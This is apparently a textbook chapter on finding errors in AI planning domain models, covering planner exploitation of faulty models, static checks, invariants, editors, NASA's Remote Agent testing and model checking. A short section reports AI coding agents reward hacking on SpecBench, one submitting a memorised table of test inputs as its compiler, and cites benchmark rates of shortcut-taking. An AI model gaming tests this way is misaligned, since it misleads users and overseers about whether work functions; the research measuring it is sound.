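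Sometimes the goal is complete and the model is accurate, but the rules it describes are bad. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves applications. A clerk can escalate an application if there are concerns about the client, and can directly approve any completed application. The planner's goal is a state that should never occur, in which an application is both escalated and approved. The planner reaches it by submitting the application, escalating it and then approving it. Its tendency to find loopholes is useful here because it reveals the flaw before an applicant does.

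One possible repair is to make `safe_client` a precondition of direct approval. If the company's software already enforces that condition, the PDDL file was wrong and the repair corrects it. If the software lets clerks approve anything, the file accurately described a bad procedure. The company then has to change the software as well, because changing only the file would make the model inaccurate.

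### Learned simulators and misspecified rewards

Machine learning researchers have other names for similar problems. A *world model* is a program, usually a neural network, that has learned from recordings to predict what actions will do. *Model exploitation* happens when an optimiser finds actions that work in the world model but fail in reality. *Reward hacking* happens when an optimiser scores highly on the stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Model exploitation roughly corresponds to planning with a wrong domain model, and reward hacking to planning for an incomplete goal.

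Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured model exploitation by running a planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search. In each round, their planner generates 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and generates new sequences similar to those. In one task, Wall, an agent has to get through a door to another room. The success rate dropped from 0.56 after 11 rounds to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Within 30 rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 problems, but it ended with a failing plan on 64 of them.

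The researchers traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the recorded images, but only one unit in the stored positions. The network learned both, so it predicted that actions would move the agent half as far as they did, and the planner chose actions that were too large. After they corrected the positions, the success rate after 30 rounds was 0.82. The usual measure of prediction error had looked normal before the correction.

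The experiment also shows the optimizer's curse. After 10 rounds, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds only 44% did, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors. Predicted cost was barely better than guessing at telling failing plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 where guessing scores 0.5.

Exploitation was far from universal, however. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had solved earlier. In the other six, this failure rate was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero.

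*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a theorem about *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. It calls two models exploitable if one ranks some policy $\pi$ above another policy $\pi'$ and the other ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$. If policies can vary continuously, for example through slight changes to the probability of each action, then any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equally good. The theorem proves only that a misleading pair of policies exists, and an optimiser might never choose the worse of the two. It also doesn't cover classical plans, because they are separate sequences of actions that can't vary continuously.

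The paper also gives a limit on how large such a reversal can be. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of an action. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and an effective planning horizon of $H$ steps, one policy can't be better than another by more than about $H^2\delta$ in one model and worse by more than that in the other. If $\delta$ is 0.001, this limit is 0.1 for a horizon of ten steps (1% of the highest possible total reward) and 10 for a horizon of 100 (10%). The limit is little help with deterministic PDDL models, because an action either leads to the predicted state or it doesn't. A single wrong effect therefore makes $\delta = 1$, and the guarantee then covers hardly more than one step.

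*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every case of model exploitation has a corresponding case of reward hacking, in which an accurate model with a different reward leads to the same wrong preference, though the reverse isn't always true. A bad choice of plan therefore doesn't by itself show whether the model or the objective was wrong, so the table above relies on comparing predictions with outcomes.

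Some of the clearest recent measurements of the effects of misspecified objectives come from programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 tasks, the largest of which was to write an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

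The visible tests are like an incomplete goal, because they run on the real program and produce no false predictions. But the gap is an imperfect measure of reward hacking, because an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails gets the same gap as one that memorises the tests. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models, as we would expect if lack of skill explains part of the gap.

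AI agents also differ in how often they take an available shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An optimal classical planner, by contrast, always takes a false shortcut if every optimal plan in its model uses one.

### Errors that planners can't use

The comparison with exploitation fails for errors that make a model too strict. Pozanco and colleagues prove the relaxation argument in the opposite direction, showing that adding preconditions, removing add effects or adding delete effects never makes an invalid plan valid. They state this for plans that never repeat a state, which is slightly too strong because the correct truck plan repeats a state in the faulty model, but their proof works for plans in general. If a model has only positive conditions and differs from the truth only in these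 ways, every plan it accepts will work. The planner may still return a suboptimal plan or none, as with the rule that a truck must have a full tank before it drives.

Such an error can still do harm when combined with a permissive one. Suppose the model includes a ferry that no longer runs. The plan that uses the ferry costs 12 and the plan by road costs 8, so an optimal planner returns the road plan. If the modeller then adds a superfluous precondition that blocks the road, the ferry plan has the lowest cost, and the planner returns a plan that can't work.

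A planner that stops at the first plan it finds selects less strongly for errors than one that keeps searching for better ones. If it picked one of the 100 equally good routes at random, the average error of its estimate would be zero instead of 2.5 standard deviations. In practice the first plan isn't random, because distance estimates from the same faulty model guide the search. Stopping early doesn't help with the faulty truck. It helped on Wall, where 11 rounds of search gave better plans than 30, but even the best stopping point left the success rate at 0.56, below the 0.82 that Tian and colleagues achieved by correcting the data.

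## Checking a domain model with editors and static analysis

A modeller can find some errors before running a planner. *Static analysis* examines the text of a model without any example plans, much as a compiler examines a program before it runs. The parser is a sensible first check because every other check needs a file that a program can read.

### Parsing and type checking

The validator VAL comes with a parser that lists a file's errors by line number. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for a planning course, warns of an error that this parser misses. PDDL names may contain hyphens, so the hyphen that introduces a type needs a space on each side. Suppose the modeller of the delivery problem leaves one space out:

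```
(:objects P1 P2 -package
          T - truck
          D A B - place)
```

In the standard reading, `-package` is the name of a third object, and every name before the first separate hyphen has the type `truck`, so the problem has four trucks and no packages. The initial state is still legal because `at` accepts trucks as well as packages. Driving P1 from A to D and P2 from B to D then reaches the goal in two steps. Some planners read `-package` as a hyphen followed by a type, so they would return a correct eight-step plan from the same file.

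If the modeller used separate predicates, `truck-at` and `package-at`, a type checker could catch the mistake, because `(package-at P1 A)` is a type error when P1 is a truck. Wickler's *Using Planning Domain Features to Facilitate Knowledge Engineering* gives an algorithm that can reveal this weakness in the original predicates. It infers types from the actions alone, giving two argument positions the same type if the same variable fills both. On a domain with dock robots and cranes, the algorithm found exactly the five types that the file declared. On the delivery domain it would find only two types, one for places and one for things that can be at a place, because both trucks and packages appear as the first argument of `at`. With separate predicates it would distinguish trucks from packages and find all three types.

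Wickler also requires every parameter of an action to appear in a positive precondition. In the delivery domain, this test catches the omission of any of the six preconditions, because each is the only one that mentions a particular parameter. For example, if `unload` lacks `(at ?t ?x)`, the crew can unload a package at any place, wherever the truck is. The test catches this error because `?x` then appears only in the effects. The test doesn't catch a forgotten `(gate-open ?from)` in `drive`, because `?from` already appears in other preconditions. It can also give false alarms, since an action that tunes a radio to any channel may correctly have no precondition about the channel.

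### Unused predicates and impossible actions

Another program in VAL reports which actions require, add and delete each predicate. For the correct delivery domain, it would list `drive` and `load` as the actions that delete `at` facts. If the modeller forgets the delete effect of `drive`, the program lists only `load`. A modeller could easily overlook this. With a separate `truck-at` predicate, the same mistake would leave the list of actions that delete `truck-at` empty, which is easier to notice.

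The program also marks predicates that never change and predicates that can only become false. In Linköping University's example, a game in which an agent hunts a monster, `pit` never changes and `alive` can only become false. Both results are correct, because pits don't move and nothing that dies comes back to life. Wickler looked for never-changing predicates in several well-known domains and found nothing interesting. The check is more useful for a new model, such as the earlier one in which no action changes `gate-open`.

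A program can find actions that can never apply by calculating which facts are reachable when it ignores delete effects. It starts with the set $R = I$, the facts of the initial state. Whenever all the positive preconditions of an action are in $R$, it adds that action's add effects to $R$, and it repeats this until $R$ stops growing. By the relaxation argument in the previous section, $R$ now contains every fact that can become true in the model, so an action with a positive precondition outside $R$ can never apply. For instance, if the road between D and B is missing from the file, "T at B" never enters $R$, so the crew can't load or unload anything at B.

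Many planners already run such an analysis before searching, according to *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017). The analysis still misses some impossible actions, such as the earlier faulty `unload`, which requires a package to be both in the truck and at a place outside it. Each fact is reachable separately, and because the program ignores delete effects, both end up in $R$. We need an invariant to show that they can't be true together.

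### Deriving an invariant

An *invariant* is a statement that is true in every reachable state. We prove an invariant by showing that it is true in the initial state and that every action preserves it. For a truck $t$, let $n_t(s)$ be the number of places $x$ for which $\mathrm{at}(t,x)$ is true in state $s$. Then "$t$ is in exactly one place" means $n_t(s)=1$.

Suppose the statement is true before an action. If the action drives $t$ from $x$ to $y$, its precondition requires $t$ to be at $x$, which by assumption is the only location of $t$. The action deletes that location and adds $y$, so $t$ still has exactly one location. Loading and unloading change only the locations of packages.

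| Action | Locations of $t$ deleted | Locations of $t$ added | $n_t$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct `drive` of $t$ to a new place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `load` or `unload` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `drive` of $t$ without its delete effect | 0 | 1 | 2 |

T starts at D only, so in the correct model it is always in exactly one place. In the faulty model the proof fails at `drive`, which contains the error.

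A program can look for invariants by trying different counts. For packages, it might first count the places where $p$ is. This count isn't constant, because `unload` adds a location without deleting one. But `unload` also deletes the fact that $p$ is in a truck, so the program can include such facts in the count:

$$m_p(s) = |\{x : \mathrm{at}(p,x) \in s\}| + |\{t : \mathrm{in}(p,t) \in s\}|.$$

Loading and unloading each delete one of these facts and add another, so $m_p$ stays at one. "P1 at A" and "P1 in T" therefore can't both be true. Planning researchers call such a pair *mutex*, short for mutually exclusive. The faulty `unload` action requires both facts, so it can never be carried out.

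When a program searches for invariants in the model with the faulty `drive`, the expected invariant is missing from its results and no error is reported, so a modeller should write down the invariants they expect before looking at the list. McCluskey and colleagues regard PDDL's lack of built-in constructs for invariants as a weakness, because modellers have to write them in another language. They describe a modelling tool, GIPO, that checks whether each action preserves the stated invariants. Given the rule about trucks, such a check fails at `drive`, so the modeller knows where to look. A program still can't work out a correction from the rule alone. In 2025, Bercher and colleagues knew of no repair method that could change a model to make two facts mutex.

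Checking whether actions are reversible can also point to errors in the model. Wickler compares pairs of actions to see whether each adds what the other deletes. The correct `drive` passes this test when paired with itself, because driving from A to D undoes driving from D to A. Without its delete effect, `drive` fails, because nothing removes the location that the first drive added. A modeller who knows that the roads are two-way should then suspect an error. But if the model tracks fuel, a correct `drive` also fails, because driving back doesn't refill the tank.

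### What the editors check

Most teams at a 2016 modelling competition used nothing more specialised than a text editor, and McCluskey and colleagues report that some didn't know other tools existed. The table describes the main tools, based partly on Strobel and Kirsch's comparison in *MyPDDL* (2020).

| Tool | What it does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| itSIMPLE | Translates diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design, into PDDL and shows what each step of a plan changes | Changes to the PDDL file don't update the diagrams |
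| myPDDL | Colours PDDL constructs only where they are legal and draws a diagram of the types | Doesn't detect misspelt predicates or arguments of the wrong type |
| PDDL extension for Visual Studio Code | Runs a parser while the modeller types, marks errors, and draws initial states and plans | Misses some errors, including the missing space if it uses VAL's parser |
| planning.domains | Provides a browser editor, benchmark problems and online planners | Colours keywords even where they are illegal |
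| Wickler's algorithms | Find types, never-changing predicates, contradictory effects and reversible actions | Find only a flat list of types, without subtypes |

Strobel and Kirsch's comparison of editors lists no feature that searches for invariants. A modeller who wants to find them has to use a separate program or work through the actions by hand.

The online planners are limited to 500 MB of memory and 30 seconds, according to *Tools to learn and work with planning models* (2025), a conference tutorial. If they return no plan, the problem may just be too large.

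Of the four editors, planning.domains has the clearest evidence of activity in 2026. Chandra (2026), in *[Tool Announcement] Planning Ontology Plugin on Planning.Domains*, announced a new plugin for it in January. The evidence is less clear for the Visual Studio Code extension. Its parsing library has reached version 11.3.0, according to Pkg Stats' *pddl-workspace*, but that doesn't prove recent maintenance. GitHub's *Issues* shows that a 2020 request for a warning about parameters without types was still open in April 2024. Modellers can still install myPDDL, but the instructions in Package Control's *myPDDL* date from 2014 and refer to an old version of its text editor. itSIMPLE looks inactive too. *itSIMPLE4.0* (2012) describes its fourth version, and the itSIMPLE Project page is in the archive of Google Code, which closed in 2016.

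*HDDL Parser* (Yousefi and Bercher, 2025) presents a recent checker, a Visual Studio Code extension for hierarchical models, which describe how to break large tasks into smaller ones. Yousefi and Bercher tested it on all 33 domains from the hierarchical part of the 2023 planning competition and found critical errors in one.

### The myPDDL user test

Strobel and Kirsch tested whether myPDDL helps beginners. Their eight participants knew some Lisp, a programming language with syntax similar to PDDL's, but had no planning experience. They received a 30-minute video tutorial a day before the test. Each participant then had six minutes to look for errors in a 54-line domain with syntax highlighting, and six minutes for another domain without it. Both domains contained 17 planted errors, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

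On average, the participants found 10.3 errors with highlighting and 7.6 without, an increase of about 36% ($p = 0.03$). Two people found all 17 errors with highlighting, and nobody did without it. Two said the colours confused them, and one of these found fewer errors with highlighting. The 36% is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight beginners, and experienced modellers might benefit less. Highlighting can't reveal a forgotten delete effect, because the action is still legal PDDL without it.

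The type diagrams reduced the average time for a correct answer about the types from 58 seconds to 33. They didn't help with a question that also required reading the actions, and most participants were confused because they had expected the diagram to be enough.

### Maturity and quality

Bercher and colleagues use a scale of four maturity levels that McCluskey and Porteous introduced in 1997:

- An *initial* model covers some of the domain but still has syntax errors.
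- A *compilable* model has correct syntax but doesn't yet describe everything that the actions do.
- A *runnable* model lets a suitable planner solve at least some of the intended problems.
- A *proven* model meets the application's requirements and is ready for practical use.

A parser can show that a model is compilable, and a planner can show that it is runnable by solving a problem with it. Even without the delete effect, the delivery model is runnable if the intended problem is to take the truck to A, because that plan works. The word "proven" may mislead, because this level depends on requirements that may not be written down.

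McCluskey and colleagues define five properties that a proven model should have. In their definitions, an *interpretation* assigns each symbol in the model a meaning in the application.

| Property | Definition | What a program can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | At least one interpretation makes every statement in the model true | Many contradictions, though finding none doesn't prove consistency for every problem |
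| Accuracy | Every statement is true under the interpretation that the requirements give | Agreement with requirements in a formal language |
| Completeness | For a given problem, the model's plans correspond exactly to the acceptable solutions | Agreement with solutions that someone has already judged |
| Adequacy | The modelling language can express enough detail for a complete model | Whether the language has a feature, such as actions with durations |
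| Operationality | A particular planner finds an acceptable plan within given resource limits | Time and memory, but not by themselves whether the plan is acceptable |

Completeness here is stricter than in the first section, where a complete model could also allow impossible actions. Operationality can change even if the model doesn't, for example when someone switches to a different planner or a slower computer.

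Some researchers measure a model's accuracy by comparing it with one that an expert wrote. For example, LAMP is a program that learns models from example plans, and its developers counted the predicates that appeared in handwritten models but were missing from LAMP's. If the expert forgot the fuel tank, a learned model that also lacks it isn't penalized for the omission.

### Consistent and wrong

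Suppose the modeller accidentally reverses the road in the precondition of `drive`:

```
:precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?to ?from))
```

The file parses and its types are correct. Every parameter appears in a precondition, each truck is always in exactly one place, and `drive` is still reversible. Even the eight-step plan remains valid and works in the world, because both roads in the delivery problem are two-way. But if the road between D and A became one-way from D to A, the model would let the truck drive only from A to D.

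The faulty action is consistent because it is true if `(road D A)` means that trucks can drive from A to D. The modeller meant that they can drive from D to A, but a static checker can't infer this from the name `road`. It would give the same result if every name in the file were a meaningless string of letters.

The same limitation applies to effects. Suppose one depot has a gate that closes behind each truck, and another has a gate that stays open. If their modellers write identical files, a static checker gives the same results for both, although at least one file is wrong about its gate. An invariant relating the gate to the trucks could expose the error, but somebody first has to find out how the real gate works. The checker will accept a false invariant if the modelled actions preserve it.

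## Testing and model checking a domain against safety requirements

A static checker can't detect that a rule about the depot gate is false, because it can compare the rule only with the rest of the file. Finding such an error requires a second description of what plans may and may not do, written separately from the domain model and in a form that people who know the application can review. A program can then test the planner's plans against this description, or search the model for any plan that violates it.

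### A second specification

NASA engineers needed such a description for Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence system that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of a week in May 1999. Its planner ran on board, so nobody could inspect a plan before the spacecraft carried it out. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested this planner and its domain model. The model consisted of constraints on activities and their timing, for example that the camera must point at an asteroid while photographing it.

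An automated test needs a *test oracle*, a program that decides whether a result is correct. The easiest oracle to build checks each plan against the planner's own model, but a planner that works properly obeys that model, so its plans would pass even if the model were wrong. Smith and colleagues therefore wrote a small set of requirements in first-order logic, translated them into English, and had spacecraft engineers review the translation.

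The same approach works for the delivery problem. Suppose again that the two packages together exceed the truck's load limit, which the modeller forgot. The requirement in English is that the truck never carries both packages at once. For a plan with states $s_0, \dots, s_n$, this becomes

$$\forall i\;\neg\bigl(\mathrm{in}(P1,T)\in s_i \,\land\, \mathrm{in}(P2,T)\in s_i\bigr).$$

The depot manager can confirm the English sentence. A plan validator accepts both the original eight-step plan and the variant that keeps P1 on board until the end, but an oracle with this formula rejects only the variant.

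Checks derived from the model could still reveal errors in the planner itself. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes a translator that turned the planner's more than 200 constraints into database queries. The oracle loaded each plan into the database and ran the queries, which took about two minutes for a typical plan. The planner's constraint language was so limited that modellers sometimes had to split one requirement into several constraints. The query language was more expressive, so Smith could write the original requirement as a single query and check that plans obeying the separate constraints also met it.

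The second specification was only partly independent, because the planning team that used the model also wrote the requirements. The engineers who reviewed the requirements could correct a misunderstanding but might not notice a missing requirement. They also reviewed the English translations, not the logical formulas, so they could miss a formula whose meaning differed from its translation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

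### Choosing the test cases

The team described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the state of the camera and the time needed to turn the spacecraft. Some parameters had infinitely many possible values, so a test engineer picked a few for each, mostly by intuition. The chosen values still allowed about 30 billion combinations, although some could never occur in operation.

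The team selected cases from these in two ways. An *all-values* set starts from a normal input known to work and changes one parameter at a time until every value has appeared. If parameter $i$ has $v_i$ values, this takes $1 + \sum_i (v_i - 1)$ cases. An *all-pairs* set includes every combination of values for any two parameters. One case covers many pairs, so for $k$ parameters with $v$ values each, the number of cases is only proportional to $(v/2)\log_2 k$.

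For example, if the truck and each of the two packages can start at D, A or B, there are 27 possible starts. An all-values set needs seven of them and an all-pairs set needs nine. The nine include every pair of starting places but only a third of the 27 combinations, so they would probably miss a fault that appears in just one combination.

An all-pairs case usually differs from the normal input in many parameters, so its failures are hard to explain. An all-values case changes only one value, so the cause of a failure must involve that value. The team therefore diagnosed the all-values failures first, then looked for the same causes in the all-pairs failures.

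The test suite had 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 extra cases for the planner's connections to other software. These add up to 267, although Smith and colleagues give the total as 289. One round of testing took 5.6 work-weeks. Running the cases and oracles took only 0.1 of a week because it was automated. Updating the cases and tools took three weeks because the model and the input formats kept changing, and reviewing the oracles' output took another week and a half. The oracles could detect that a plan was missing or wrong, but a person had to find the cause.

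### The bugs and the gaps

The table shows how the team found the bugs. A *convergence* bug means the planner found no plan within the time limit, and a *correctness* bug means it produced a wrong plan. Interface bugs were in the connections to other software, and engine bugs were in the planning program itself.

| Type of bug | All-values tests | Only all-pairs tests | Other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
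| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

The two test sets together found 88% of the known convergence and correctness bugs, but only about half of the other known bugs. These figures exclude any bugs that nobody has found. Adding the all-pairs cases raised the number of bugs found from 104 to 129. Nearly half of the additional bugs were convergence bugs, perhaps because the planner tends to run out of time when several constraints interact.

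The counts also don't reliably show what share of the errors were in the domain model. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) attributes about 45% of the planner's 233 problem reports to the model and less than 10% to the engine, but engine bugs make up 30% in the table.

The all-pairs tests missed a bug that depended on three parameters: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next opportunity to photograph asteroids, and the time needed to turn towards the first asteroid. The team noticed the bug by chance while integrating the software. A single equation relates the three times, so someone who had analysed the model could have calculated which values to test.

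Other gaps came from wrong assumptions about the input. The tests allowed at most 20 minutes for a turn, but some real turns took more than an hour. Two months before the flight, the mission replaced a six-day scenario with a two-day one, which removed the spare time between activities. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new scenario exposed no new bugs and in another that it caused new convergence failures. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, supports the second version. It reports 22 change requests for the planner in 1999, most of them because the planner couldn't find a plan in time.

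By then it was too late to extend the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on when the spacecraft might need a new plan. Two days contain 172,800 possible start times, counted to the nearest second. The engineers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 times at which the plan's structure would change, and tested 88 cases at, near or between them. These tests exposed two more bugs. The engineers also calculated that the planner would fail to produce a plan for about one start time in 200, and they prepared a procedure for that case.

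### What stopped the experiment

The planner showed no fault in flight. It also handled an input that the team hadn't tested, because the file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground. But it produced only a few plans in space, and Smith and colleagues write that they had no objective measure of its reliability.

The failure was in the executive, the component that carries out the plans. On the morning after the experiment began, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't switched off the ion engine as planned. One process in the executive had checked for a new message, found none, and then begun waiting for one. The message arrived between the check and the wait, so the process missed it. The process that would have sent the next message was waiting for a reply, so neither could continue. The team stopped the experiment after it had met about 70% of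 its objectives, and met the rest in a six-hour run later that week.

This deadlock had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground, because it required very unlikely timing. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive two years earlier, as they report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They used Spin, a *model checker*, a program that explores the states a system can reach and looks for violations of a stated property. Spin tries every possible order of events, including orders that almost never occur in tests. The team had not checked the part that later failed, because the developers hadn't written it yet.

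### Measuring coverage

A *coverage measure* describes how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. In ordinary programming, a common one is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. In 2000, Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure designed for planners, so they couldn't tell whether they had too few test cases or more than they needed.

They proposed counting the constraints that each plan uses, in each form the model can apply them. Feather and Smith's oracle already reported part of this information. A plan in which the engine never runs trivially satisfies a rule about engine thrust, so a hundred such plans are no evidence that the rule works. Two other proposals were to test combinations of goals that compete for the same resource in different ways, and to choose start times by analysing the spare time in a plan, as the engineers did for the 88 cases.

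For a PDDL model, the result depends heavily on what we count. The table gives the coverage of the original eight-step delivery plan.

| Unit | In the model | Used by the plan | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action schemas | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Actions with all names filled in | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Reachable states | 48 | 9 | 19% |
| Transitions | 112 | 8 | 7% |

This single test covers every schema without putting both packages in the truck, so it can't reveal the missing load limit. A test suite that covered all 112 transitions would include the overloaded truck, and an oracle with the load requirement would catch it. But even that suite wouldn't exercise anything the model leaves out, such as the fuel tank.

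Coverage can also be measured over the requirements instead of the model. In a later method by Franco Raimondi and colleagues, a program turns each requirement into several "trap formulas", which test how each elementary condition affects whether the whole requirement holds. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies each formula. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, object that this method ignores the goal the planner will have in practice, so a real plan might never exercise the condition being tested.

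### Searching a model for unsafe plans

Instead of testing selected plans, a model checker can search for any sequence of actions that violates a requirement. Someone first translates the domain model into the checker's language and states the requirement as a property in temporal logic. In this logic, $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ is always true, and $\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ is true at some point. The load requirement is

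$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\bigl(\mathrm{in}(P1,T) \land \mathrm{in}(P2,T)\bigr).$$

The checker starts from the initial state, applies every possible action, and repeats this for each new state. In the delivery model it finds a *counterexample*, a sequence of actions that leads to a violation: drive to A, load P1, drive to D, drive to B and load P2. If the modeller then changes `load` so that it requires an empty truck, 45 of the 48 states are still reachable. The checker finds no violation in any of them, which proves the property for these packages, places and starting positions, but a problem with more packages needs a new search.

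In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues built a program that translates models from ASPEN, the planner on the Earth Observing 1 satellite, into Spin's language. Each activity becomes a process with two steps, its start and its end. The translation keeps the order of these steps but not how long the activities take.

They demonstrated it on a small invented rover that drills into the ground, transmits the results and recharges its battery. To get a plan from Spin, they asked it to prove that no transmission can ever finish, so that any counterexample would be a plan with a transmission. In the counterexample Spin returned, the rover transmits before it has drilled, because the model lacked the precondition that the data buffer must be full. They added it, along with the effect that transmitting empties the buffer, and ran Spin again.

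This time Spin found no plan at all. Drilling uses 70 units of power and transmitting uses 30, while the battery starts with 75 and gains 25 from charging. That is just enough to do both, but the model requires at least 10 units to remain. With the initial charge raised to 85 and the battery's capacity raised from 100 to 110, Spin found a correct plan. A final search confirmed that no transmission can happen without drilling first. Changing the battery is harmless here because the rover is invented, but the modeller of a real rover would have to measure its battery, and the result that no plan exists might be correct.

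Havelund and colleagues checked whether the Earth Observing 1 satellite could ever read from its recorder and write to it at the same time. The model had more than 100 activities and about 7,300 lines. Spin found no violation in the 2.5 billion states it explored, which took 2.6 days on one processor or eight hours on eight. The search was incomplete, so this is strong evidence but not a proof. We can't calculate what percentage of the states Spin covered without knowing the total.

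The translation leaves out durations, so the check couldn't have revealed the satellite's earlier fault, in which the recorder stopped about two seconds too soon. Other model checkers can represent time, including UPPAAL, which Cesta and colleagues used in their work on the Mars Express planner.

### Counterexamples that no planner would return

The five-action counterexample for the truck delivers nothing, so a planner would never return it as a plan. Shrinah and Eder object that model checkers often produce such counterexamples because researchers do not specify a goal. A modeller who tries to remove the counterexample may add an unnecessary precondition and rule out plans that would work.

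Shrinah and Eder take their practical example from *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005), which examines whether a planner could waste a spacecraft's resources. The goal was to schedule five activities that produce data, with a buffer that holds only four blocks. In the counterexample, the spacecraft carries out both of its data-consuming activities while the buffer is empty, then fills the buffer with four blocks and has no room for a fifth. Shrinah and Eder point out that this sequence misses the goal, so a sound planner would never return it. That is true, but the counterexample may still be informative. If the real spacecraft can't process data from an empty buffer, the model lacks a precondition, as the rover model did.

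Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to include the goal in the search. Let $p$ be the condition that must always hold and $g$ the goal. The model checker tries to prove

$$\neg\bigl(\mathbf{F}\,\neg p \,\land\, \mathbf{F}\,g\bigr),$$

which means that no sequence both violates $p$ and reaches $g$. They also change the model so that no action is possible once the goal holds. Otherwise the checker could reach the goal safely and then continue until something goes wrong. A planner can do the same job: it looks for a plan that reaches the goal and violates the requirement, and if an exhaustive search finds none, every plan for that goal is safe.

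They tried this on Cave Diving, a competition domain in which a diver photographs an underwater location. Every swim and every photograph uses up one oxygen tank. The safety requirement is that the diver is never away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. They made four checks, with these results:

- With no goal, the diver prepares one tank, enters the water, swims to the first location and has no tank left for the return.
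- With only the photograph as the goal, the diver takes two tanks, uses the second one for the photograph and again can't return.
- With the full goal, which includes returning to the surface, but without the stop at the goal, the diver completes the mission safely, then dives again and drowns.
- With the full goal and the stop, the search finds no counterexample.

The last result is correct, but it is not a hard test of the method because the goal already contains most of the safety requirement. In this model, a diver without a tank can't swim back to the entrance, so any plan that ends at the surface must have been safe underwater. Shrinah and Eder also simplified the domain to a single diver and did not verify their translation into Spin's language.

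In the delivery problem, whether the missing load limit matters depends on the goal. If both packages must reach D, the overloaded truck can drive back and unload them, completing one of the optimal eight-action plans, so the missing limit is a real danger. If only P1 has to reach D, four actions are enough and the truck doesn't need to collect P2.

In this second case, the modified model still allows a counterexample. The truck can pick up P1, drive through D to collect P2, return to D and only then unload P1. The truck is overloaded on the last drive, but the plan reaches the goal only with its final action, so stopping at the goal doesn't exclude it. Shrinah and Eder define a valid counterexample as one without needless steps such as this detour, but their modification removes only the steps after the goal. The extra counterexample is a false alarm if the planner always finds the shortest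 plan, but it matters if the planner may take detours.

Including the goal also changes how many states the search explores. In an artificial model with an unsafe state on the way to the goal, Spin explored more states than in an open search because it had to continue from the unsafe state to the goal. When the model contained no error, Spin explored fewer states because it could stop at the goal. MIPS-XXL, the planner that Shrinah and Eder tested, explored more states than in an open search once the goal was more than three steps away.

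The result holds only for one goal and one initial state. Shrinah and Eder consider this acceptable because a planner also works on one problem at a time, and they suggest repeating the check for every goal if there are only a few. For Deep Space 1, whose goals changed two months before the flight, an open search would have covered the new goals too. A modeller can run the open search first, then add the goal to find which counterexamples a planner could return.

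### Comparing a model with a trusted one

If a correct model already exists, a program can compare a new one with it directly. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) calls two domain models *functionally equivalent* if they can solve the same planning problems for any set of objects. The paper's program, also named D-VAL, tries to prove this in two steps. First, it uses a planner to look for redundant actions, whose effects a sequence of other actions can also produce, and removes any it finds. Then it uses a second program to look for a one-to-one match between the two models' predicates that makes the remaining actions the same.

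For example, another modeller might write the delivery domain using `inside` instead of `in` and `linked` instead of `road`. D-VAL can match the names and prove that the models are equivalent. If that modeller forgets the delete effect of `drive`, no such match exists. Unlike a model checker, D-VAL doesn't need an initial state, so its result also covers problems with a thousand packages.

Shrinah and colleagues tested D-VAL on 75 comparisons from 13 competition domains, each of which took less than 43 seconds. D-VAL works only for a basic part of PDDL, and the two models must describe states with the same number of predicates. If two actions in a model have the same effects, the tool can still prove that the models are equivalent, but it can't prove that they aren't.

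Equivalent models can also accept different plans. Suppose the new model has an extra action that takes a truck along two roads in one step. D-VAL removes this action as redundant, because two ordinary drives have the same effect, and counts the models as equivalent. To carry out a plan that uses the extra action, the crew would have to replace that action with the two drives. A claim about the minimum number of actions would also be wrong.

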